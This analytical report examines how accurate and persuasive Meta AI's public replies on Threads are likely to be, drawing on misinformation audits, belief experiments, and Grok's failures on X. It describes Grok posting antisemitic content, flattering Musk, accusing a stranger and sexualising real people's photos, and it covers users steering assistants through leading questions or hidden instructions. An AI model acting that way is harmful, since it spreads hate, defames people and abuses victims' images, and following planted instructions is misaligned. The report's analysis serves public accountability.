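A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The last term accounts for one-sided support, so that support adds little to the helpfulness score. X's main scoring model requires a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and sets several other conditions.

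The model also pulls every score towards zero, as if about nine extra raters had found each note no more helpful than expected. A note with *k* real ratings therefore has to exceed expectations by an average of 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*). That is about 0.47 for a note with 51 ratings and about 0.56 for one with 22, so a typical LLM note had to be rated further above expectations than a typical human note. The actual penalty may have been smaller, because since late 2025 X has also used a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

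When the researchers allowed for timing, the gap in display rates mostly disappeared. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed 27.9% of the LLM's notes and 27.0% of the human-written ones. When the LLM and a person had written notes within an hour of each other, X displayed 21.6% of the LLM's notes and 22.8% of the human-written ones.

These results are encouraging about what LLMs can write, but they don't apply directly to public replies. The system could decline to write a note, and raters kept other users from seeing most of the notes it did write. If @meta.ai answered the same posts, every answer would appear at once, including those that raters would have rejected. Raters also judge helpfulness, which is related to accuracy but not the same. They marked the LLM's notes as unnecessary more often than human ones, often because the LLM had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual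 claim.

Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta published only 6% of the notes proposed on its own platforms, and judged its system too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend the pilot to more countries. People in the Threads test countries are therefore unlikely to get reviewed notes soon, and if they did, each note would probably take a long time to appear.

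### Tests of Meta AI

Several audits have tested Meta AI on false claims in the news, though in private chats and not on Threads. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks leading chatbots about such claims. In August 2025, the ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025). The chatbots had also stopped declining to answer, so when NewsGuard counted refusals as failures, the rate fell from 49% to 35%.

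The technology news site The Decoder reported that Meta AI repeated false claims in 40% of cases, the same as ChatGPT. Anthropic's Claude had the lowest rate, at 10%, and Inflection's chatbot the highest, at 56.67%. These percentages are all multiples of one-thirtieth, so each score probably comes from 30 answers, of which Meta AI got 12 wrong. With a sample that small, its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. The audit also took place eight months before Meta released Muse Spark, so it is poor evidence about the current assistant.

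In January 2026, 11 chatbots including Meta AI repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard repeated the audit in May, the month the Threads test began, but its public announcement includes no scores.

NewsGuard ran the most relevant audit with the American broadcaster NPR in mid-July, about a week after Meta announced Muse Spark 1.1. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. Researchers asked six chatbots, including Meta AI and Grok, two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

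NPR counted an answer as a successful debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. It counted "muddled" answers, which did only some of these, as failures. The six chatbots succeeded about three-quarters of the time on average, but Meta AI's own rate could have been noticeably higher or lower.

One of Meta AI's failures shows what could go wrong on Threads. The researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such report. The story came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. A reply on Threads would probably be much shorter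 and might omit the warning.

Meta told NPR that it builds protections into every stage, from filtering training data to safety training. Google objected that questions like these are rare and don't represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the one-in-four failure rate as typical of all answers, but people are likely to ask about false stories in the news under a viral post.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user tells them to look at the evidence again. Someone in a private chat can easily do that, but on Threads, other readers may see only the first answer.

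A larger limitation of these audits is that they use only false claims. A chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score, yet it would be useless on Threads if, as on X, about half of the posts people question are true. In an experiment reported in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), an early version of ChatGPT identified 90% of false headlines as false but labelled only 15% of true headlines as true. Its answers did not improve readers' ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Newer models with web search are probably much better at confirming true claims, but an audit of Meta AI would need to include true claims to test this.

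### Spanish, Arabic and Malay

NPR asked its questions in English. A better source for Spanish is *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), a NewsGuard audit of ten leading chatbots in seven languages. The chatbots produced more false claims in Spanish than in English. They did even worse in Russian and Chinese, with failure rates above 50% when answers that didn't address the claim were also counted as failures.

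The audit is from 2025, and chatbots have improved since, so its rates are out of date. The gap between languages may have persisted, because part of it probably comes from the sources available to a chatbot. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack that found AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Models were much more accurate when their training data included relevant fact-checks. Spanish has many news outlets and several established fact-checking organisations, so a well-known rumour in Mexico may be easier to check than a minor one in English.

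Evidence relevant to Arabic is less direct. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked chatbots about China's government and leaders. The answers were more favourable in Chinese than in English, apparently because the government controls so much of what people publish in Chinese. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Saudi Arabia tightly restricts its press, so @meta.ai could give a more favourable account of Saudi politics in Arabic than in English. But people in more than 20 countries publish in Arabic, some of them hostile to the Saudi government, which should weaken the effect.

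The accuracy of replies in Malay is harder to judge. The web has less text in Malay than in Spanish or Arabic, and a false claim about a Malaysian state election may have no published correction when somebody asks about it. Many Malaysians also read English, so the assistant has more sources if it searches in both languages. It may therefore answer questions in Malay well when they are about international stories but not when they are about local ones.

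### Whether readers believe the answers

Whether an answer is right or wrong matters little if nobody believes it. In most experiments, people change their minds after a chatbot checks a claim, and they also do so when the chatbot is wrong.

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested whether asking a chatbot about political headlines changed how much 705 Americans trusted them. Each participant rated eight headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale from complete distrust to complete trust, then asked the chatbot about each one and rated it again. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.1, searched the web and gave a verdict followed by a short explanation with sources. One version drew on left-leaning news outlets and another on right-leaning ones. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second.

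The table gives the average change in trust, in points on that scale:

| Chatbot's verdict | Headline | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Correct | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrong | True | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| Wrong | False | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| "Unverifiable" | True | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| "Unverifiable" | False | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot wrongly rejected a true headline, trust fell by about as much as it rose after a correct confirmation. Participants resisted somewhat more when the chatbot endorsed a false headline. Leaving out "unverifiable" answers, these figures suggest that a chatbot would have to judge roughly half of the true headlines correctly to do more good than harm, but only about a quarter to a third of the false ones. This calculation is rough because people may have been easier to persuade about the headlines that the chatbot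 got wrong. The chatbots in the experiment were right 80% to 91% of the time, so their overall effect was good.

An "unverifiable" verdict usually lowered trust in headlines, including some true ones. So if @meta.ai replies that it cannot confirm a post about a stopped train, some readers will probably trust the post less.

The chatbot's political slant had little effect. It made no clear difference to how well a chatbot reduced trust in false headlines, though people trusted a chatbot's correct confirmation of a headline less when both the chatbot and the headline were far from their own politics. When participants could choose, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning version and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

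The participants rated each headline again just after the chatbot's verdict, but no comparison group rated the headlines twice without a verdict. Some participants may have changed their rating because they thought the researchers expected it. The experiment measured trust immediately, so it is unclear how much of the change lasted.

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault and colleagues report a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans in which seeing an LLM's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when participants knew that the fact-check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Perplexity's name had no such effect. Participants' opinions of Elon Musk, who is closely associated with Grok, may have affected how they judged its answers. Replies from @meta.ai all carry Meta's name, and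 the protest in May suggests that some readers would discount them for that reason.

Fact-checks still seem to work when people know that AI was involved. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three online experiments with 3,978 participants in total. They attributed fact-checks either to humans or to a process in which AI wrote the fact-check or retrieved one written by a human. The fact-checks helped participants tell true claims from false ones even when they knew about the AI.

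Hegemann studied behaviour as well as belief. The September 2025 experiment, which aimed to recruit 2,000 Republicans, showed participants fictional posts in the style of Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. It randomly assigned whether a post had a fact-check and what kind. In a summary for LSE USAPP (2025), a blog on American politics, Hegemann suggested that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misleading posts. The experiment is closer to Threads than a chatbot conversation would be, because participants saw the fact-checks without asking for them.

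In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against their reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This surprised many researchers because people usually keep believing conspiracy theories even when they see evidence against them.

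In a follow-up with just under 1,000 participants, Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations reduced belief in both groups, with no significant difference, so the arguments probably mattered more than who seemed to be making them.

This kind of persuasion doesn't depend on the claims being true. He and colleagues cite a preliminary 2026 study by Costello and colleagues that found LLMs were as good at increasing belief in conspiracy theories as at reducing it.

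### Readers who did not ask

Participants in the conspiracy experiments spent several minutes discussing their own reasons with a chatbot, while a bystander on Threads sees one short reply to somebody else's question. If the reply doesn't address why the bystander believes the claim, it will probably do little to change a firmly held belief. The 20% drop is therefore too optimistic an estimate for public replies about conspiracy theories.

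Most claims in a thread are not firmly held beliefs, though. Someone who has just read that a train line has stopped is not particularly attached to the idea, and a one-sentence answer may be enough to settle whether it is true. The experiments with written fact-checks suggest that reading one is often enough, without any conversation.

Another large difference is attention, since researchers pay participants to read a fact-check, while people scrolling through Threads can ignore it. If a reply moves a careful reader by one point on a five-point scale and only one person in ten reads it carefully, the average effect on everyone who comes across it could be about a tenth of a point. Inattention would reduce the effects of good and bad answers alike.

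Other people's replies may also change how the assistant's answer affects readers' beliefs. In an experiment, the chatbot's verdict is usually the last thing a participant reads before answering. In a thread, the next person to reply may call the assistant biased or post a link that contradicts it. Such a reply could lead readers to reject the assistant's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

Asking the assistant whether a post is true might make readers doubt the post before the assistant answers. Wack and Warren found some evidence against this when they asked 1,000 American adults in September 2026 how often Grok judges the claims it checks to be true. The median answer was in the 45% to 54% range, which matches what Grok does. People who expect about half of the answers to be "true" have little reason to treat a tag as an accusation, but they do have a reason to wait for the answer,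 so a wrong one does more harm to the person who wrote the post.

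## Failures of Grok's public replies

Agreement rates reflect an assistant's everyday mistakes, which are scattered and mostly unremarkable. Grok has also had four much larger failures on X, in which many of its public posts went wrong over a few hours or days.

These incidents show what can go wrong when an assistant answers in public, but they don't show how often it does, because journalists are much more likely to report that a chatbot praised Hitler than that it got a football score wrong. The reports are more useful for working out what caused each failure and whether the same thing could happen on Threads.

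### Off-topic replies about South Africa, May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering questions about unrelated subjects with comments on "white genocide" in South Africa, an allegation that the country's government strongly denies. The questions were about a streaming service's new name, video games and baseball, according to an Associated Press report, Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial...* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes an exchange in which a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. Grok supplied them, then discussed attacks on white farmers.

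Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok with a photo she had taken at a dog show and the question "is this true?" Grok replied about white genocide. LLM answers usually vary, but Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that somebody had written the response into the system.

xAI largely confirmed this late on Thursday. It said an employee had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that an LLM receives along with each question, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI called it unauthorised. 404 Media put the length of the episode at "a few hours", and the replies appeared to have stopped spreading by Thursday.

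The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed, but Grok failed again less than eight weeks later.

### Antisemitic posts, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (NPR, via Michigan Public, 2025) describes a thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot. Grok accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in that month's Texas floods, tagged an X account as hers, and then made an antisemitic remark about the surname on the account. The account appeared to have nothing to do with her, and NPR found a 2021 TikTok video that seemed to be the source of the screenshot.

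Even without that remark, Grok would have publicly accused a stranger of something vile. A more polite assistant could make the same mistake if a user asked it who was in a picture.

xAI apologised that Friday. As quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back old instructions. They told Grok to reflect the tone and context of posts, to reply like a human and not to worry about offending people. As a result, Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused or answered responsibly, and it reinforced any hate speech it found there.

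The update was live for 16 hours before xAI suspended the replies. xAI said it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July. If it meant California time, at least three hours passed before the replies stopped, despite the monitoring it had promised in May. xAI later removed the old code, rebuilt the system and published the new prompt.

Another instruction may have contributed. Over the preceding weekend, xAI had told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. NPR reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from this line, which xAI removed on the Tuesday. The timing fits xAI's explanation somewhat better, because the line had been in place for at least a day before the update on Monday night. xAI evidently didn't consider the line the main problem, since the revised instructions included it with an added demand for "empirical evidence", according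 to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Czopek (2025), writing for PolitiFact, thought that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed too.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the offensive posts. If Grok was already posting about 8,000 English answers an hour, as it did later that year, it posted about 128,000 in those 16 hours. Even 1,000 antisemitic answers would have been less than 1% of that total, so a company could report excellent average performance for a day when its assistant did something indefensible.

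### Praise of Elon Musk, November 2025

In November, Grok began ranking Musk above almost anyone users compared him with. It called him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Albert Einstein, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. In another post, it said it would vaporise Slovakia to save Musk's brain.

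It is unclear how long this lasted. Engadget said it began in "the last couple days", while The Express Tribune's *Grok AI makes bizarre claims* (21 November 2025) said people had noticed the pattern over the past week. The posts then began to disappear from X, apparently because xAI was deleting them.

Musk said that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that users had worded their questions to draw out absurd answers. Some probably had, since the joke was easy to join in. But The Daily Beast's *Musk Makes His Hitler-Loving Chatbot Praise Him as a Handsome Genius* objected that many of the questions were open-ended. Loaded wording can't fully explain the flattery if neutral questions produced it too.

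The reported fix also suggests that Grok could have come to flatter Musk without anyone asking it to, because it treated his posts as evidence. According to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, xAI changed the system prompt to limit Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources. This is weak evidence, since Particle.news is a news aggregator and no fuller report of the change seems to exist. But it is consistent with The Decoder's report in July that records of Grok 4's reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts before it answered questions on subjects such as abortion and immigration.

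### Sexualised images, from December 2025

The most harmful failure involved photo editing. Users could tag Grok's account to have it edit a photo, and it posted the result publicly. In late December, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in sexual poses. Requests increased sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

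Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that researches online abuse, each estimated how many images were sexualised:

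| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The estimates differ partly because the Times counted only women and chose a conservative figure, while CCDH's definition included people in swimwear or underwear. The published figures don't separate edited photographs from pictures of invented people, so neither total is a count of real victims.

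CCDH also estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. It found 101 such images in its sample and scaled that count up to Grok's total of 4.6 million images. Because the count is small, the true number could by chance be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Grok made one of the images of children from a selfie the child had taken before school. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Some images remained available at their direct addresses after X had removed the posts.

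Unlike the three earlier failures, this one has a measured rate, because the Times and CCDH examined large collections of Grok's images instead of the examples that had already attracted attention.

X at first put the responsibility on users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that in early January, X's Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 8 January, X restricted image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The Independent dates the restriction to 9 January, perhaps because of the time difference, and further limits on undressing people in photos to 14 January.

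X said nobody would be able to use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests to show women in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to let people make sexual images in private.

The fix may not have lasted. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in October that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't state when those tests were done or whether they used the public account.

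### How governments responded

On 11 January, the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) ordered a temporary restriction on access to Grok in Malaysia, later one of Meta's five test countries. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026), the commission found that people had repeatedly used Grok to make unlawful material, including manipulated sexual images of women and minors. LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026) reports that Malaysia and Indonesia were the first countries to block Grok. Two days after the order, Malaysia announced legal action against X and xAI.

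The commission restored access to Grok on 23 January, ending the restriction after 12 days. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026) describes a meeting on 21 January at which the commission, the communications ministry and X reviewed Grok's safeguards and X's compliance with Malaysian law. According to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency, the commission restored access after considering X's explanations and "initial confirmation" that the required measures were in place, and said it would keep monitoring Grok.

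The commission had also appointed solicitors, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026), but the outcome of the legal action is unclear.

Less than four months later, Meta opened its test in Malaysia, where the regulator had recently shown that it would restrict a public assistant at short notice. This may have made Meta more careful there, but the company has not said whether it influenced the design.

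Britain's investigation has taken much longer. Ofcom, the communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal case a week later. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new limits on 15 January but kept the case open. On 14 October, it narrowed the case to X's duties to protect people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had not decided whether X broke the law. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

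British law also treats public and private assistants differently. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms*, a summary by the law firm Katten, explains that the Online Safety Act covers AI-generated content that users share on a platform as it does content they make themselves. A chatbot can fall outside the Act if it talks only to the person using it, doesn't search multiple websites and cannot make pornography. An assistant that posts its answers in a thread would fail the first condition.

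The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network and sent the Commission a report on them beforehand. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that X had produced three annual risk reports under the Act, none of which assessed Grok. As of early December, the Commission had not reached a decision, and a separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people was just taking effect.

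None of Meta's test countries is in the EU or the UK, so these cases don't directly affect the current test. They could matter a lot if Meta expands the test to Europe, because a decision that X should have assessed Grok before adding it to the network would be an obvious precedent for @meta.ai.

### Four causes, and whether they apply to Threads

Most of the incidents had more than one cause. The table sorts them by the explanations that xAI and outside observers gave.

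| Cause | Where it contributed | Could it happen on Threads? |
|---|---|---|
| A change to the operator's instructions | May and July 2025 | Yes |
| Steering by users | July 2025, the image abuse and perhaps November 2025 | Yes |
| Imitation of the surrounding thread | July 2025 | Yes, if the assistant reads other people's posts |
| Image editing without adequate limits | From December 2025 | Not while replies are text-only |

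Any company that runs an assistant can change the assistant's instructions, and a small change can affect all of its answers at once. Meta has warned that it may update Meta AI's instructions frequently. Meta presumably reviews those changes, but xAI also had a review process in May 2025, and an employee got around it.

Meta has less reason than xAI to give its assistant a political slant, since it doesn't sell Meta AI as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. The greater risk is probably an instruction that seems harmless, such as xAI's request for engaging, human-sounding replies, which any social media company could have written. Outsiders can read the prompts that xAI publishes, but Meta doesn't appear to have published the ones behind @meta.ai.

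Users can steer a chatbot by asking leading questions, building up to a request gradually or hiding instructions in the material it reads. Pranksters and propagandists have more reason to try this when the chatbot replies in public, because a successful attempt produces a post from the company's own account instead of a screenshot of a private chat.

In Meta's tests, later versions of Muse Spark resisted hidden instructions much better than the April model did. But @meta.ai has many critics on Threads, and some of them would presumably like to make it post replies that embarrass Meta.

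Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate the role of user prompts. Musk said in July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and blamed prompting again in November, and X warned users over the images in January. Users asked for much of what Grok posted, but xAI decided which requests Grok would agree to. After its own investigation in July, xAI put most of the blame on Grok's instructions.

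**Imitation.** An LLM continues the text it receives, so hostile posts in a thread can push it towards a hostile reply even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. Meta AI is exposed to the same risk because it has to read at least some of a conversation to provide context on it. The account also invites people to tag it for "comedy", and it has to pay some attention to a thread's tone to write a joke that fits. Meta could reduce the risk by having the assistant use other people's posts only as information about the subject, although this would probably make its jokes worse.

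Milder imitation would be much harder to notice than Grok's praise of Hitler. If everyone in a thread assumes that a minister is corrupt, an assistant might adopt the assumption in an otherwise accurate answer. Newspapers would be unlikely to report it, and most people in the thread would see nothing wrong.

Social Media Today reported at the launch that @meta.ai's public replies were text-only for now. Meta's announcement doesn't mention this limit, and the company doesn't appear to have confirmed it since. If the report is correct and still current, nobody can use the account to repeat the image abuse seen on X, though the words "for now" suggest that Meta may add images later.

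A text-only assistant can still sexualise people. During the July failure, users got Grok to write violent rape narratives, according to Michigan Public. Such text is less likely than a realistic picture to convince anyone that the events happened, but finding it under one's own post could still be frightening.

### Whether Meta is more careful

When the test began, Engadget considered Meta generally more cautious about its chatbot's safeguards than X, which had always promoted Grok as a provocateur. But it also thought it reasonable to wonder whether users could manipulate @meta.ai in the ways that X had blamed for some of Grok's failures.

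There is good evidence for the first view. xAI told Grok to be willing to make politically incorrect claims, and Vergnolle reports, citing internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Meta tested Muse Spark extensively for safety before releasing it.

The best historical support for the worry is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users baited it into making racist and antisemitic statements within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down and apologised. Microsoft had not intended Tay to be provocative, so a cautious company can evidently have this problem too.

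Tay is old evidence, though. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that hateful output was a recurring problem in language models before November 2022. Developers have since put much more work into removing it, and a 2026 model with ordinary safeguards should be far harder to bait than Tay was. An outburst like Grok's in July 2025 is therefore probably less likely on Threads than it was on X. Meta's caution protects less against confident factual errors, such as naming the wrong person in a video, because safety filters don't flag those as policy violations.

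### Errors by @meta.ai since May

No news report appears to document a specific false or offensive reply by @meta.ai on Threads between the launch in May and early December 2026. The complaints in May were about the account itself, not particular wrong answers.

Mishaps with Meta's Muse agent are poor evidence about Meta AI's replies on Threads, because Muse has access to much more personal information than @meta.ai does. BNN Bloomberg's *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), a Reuters story from November, describes actions that Muse took without being asked. Employees worried that it might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data.

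In October, Meta's automated security systems wrongly took down the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, shortly before a day of demonstrations. Meta said that software reading Instagram pages in rapid bursts had made the account look like a bot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*). Many commenters suspected political censorship instead. That mistake didn't involve a chatbot's answer either, but @meta.ai would probably face the same suspicion if it wrongly rejected a post from one side of an election campaign.

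Journalists are interested in Meta's AI mistakes, so they would probably have noticed if @meta.ai had spent a day praising Hitler. The lack of such reports makes a failure on the scale of Grok's in July 2025 unlikely, though a short one in Malay or Arabic could have gone unnoticed by the English-language press. It is almost no evidence about ordinary errors. If a reply wrongly told 40 people in Kuala Lumpur that a road was open, somebody might correct it in the thread, but it would be very unlikely to make the news.
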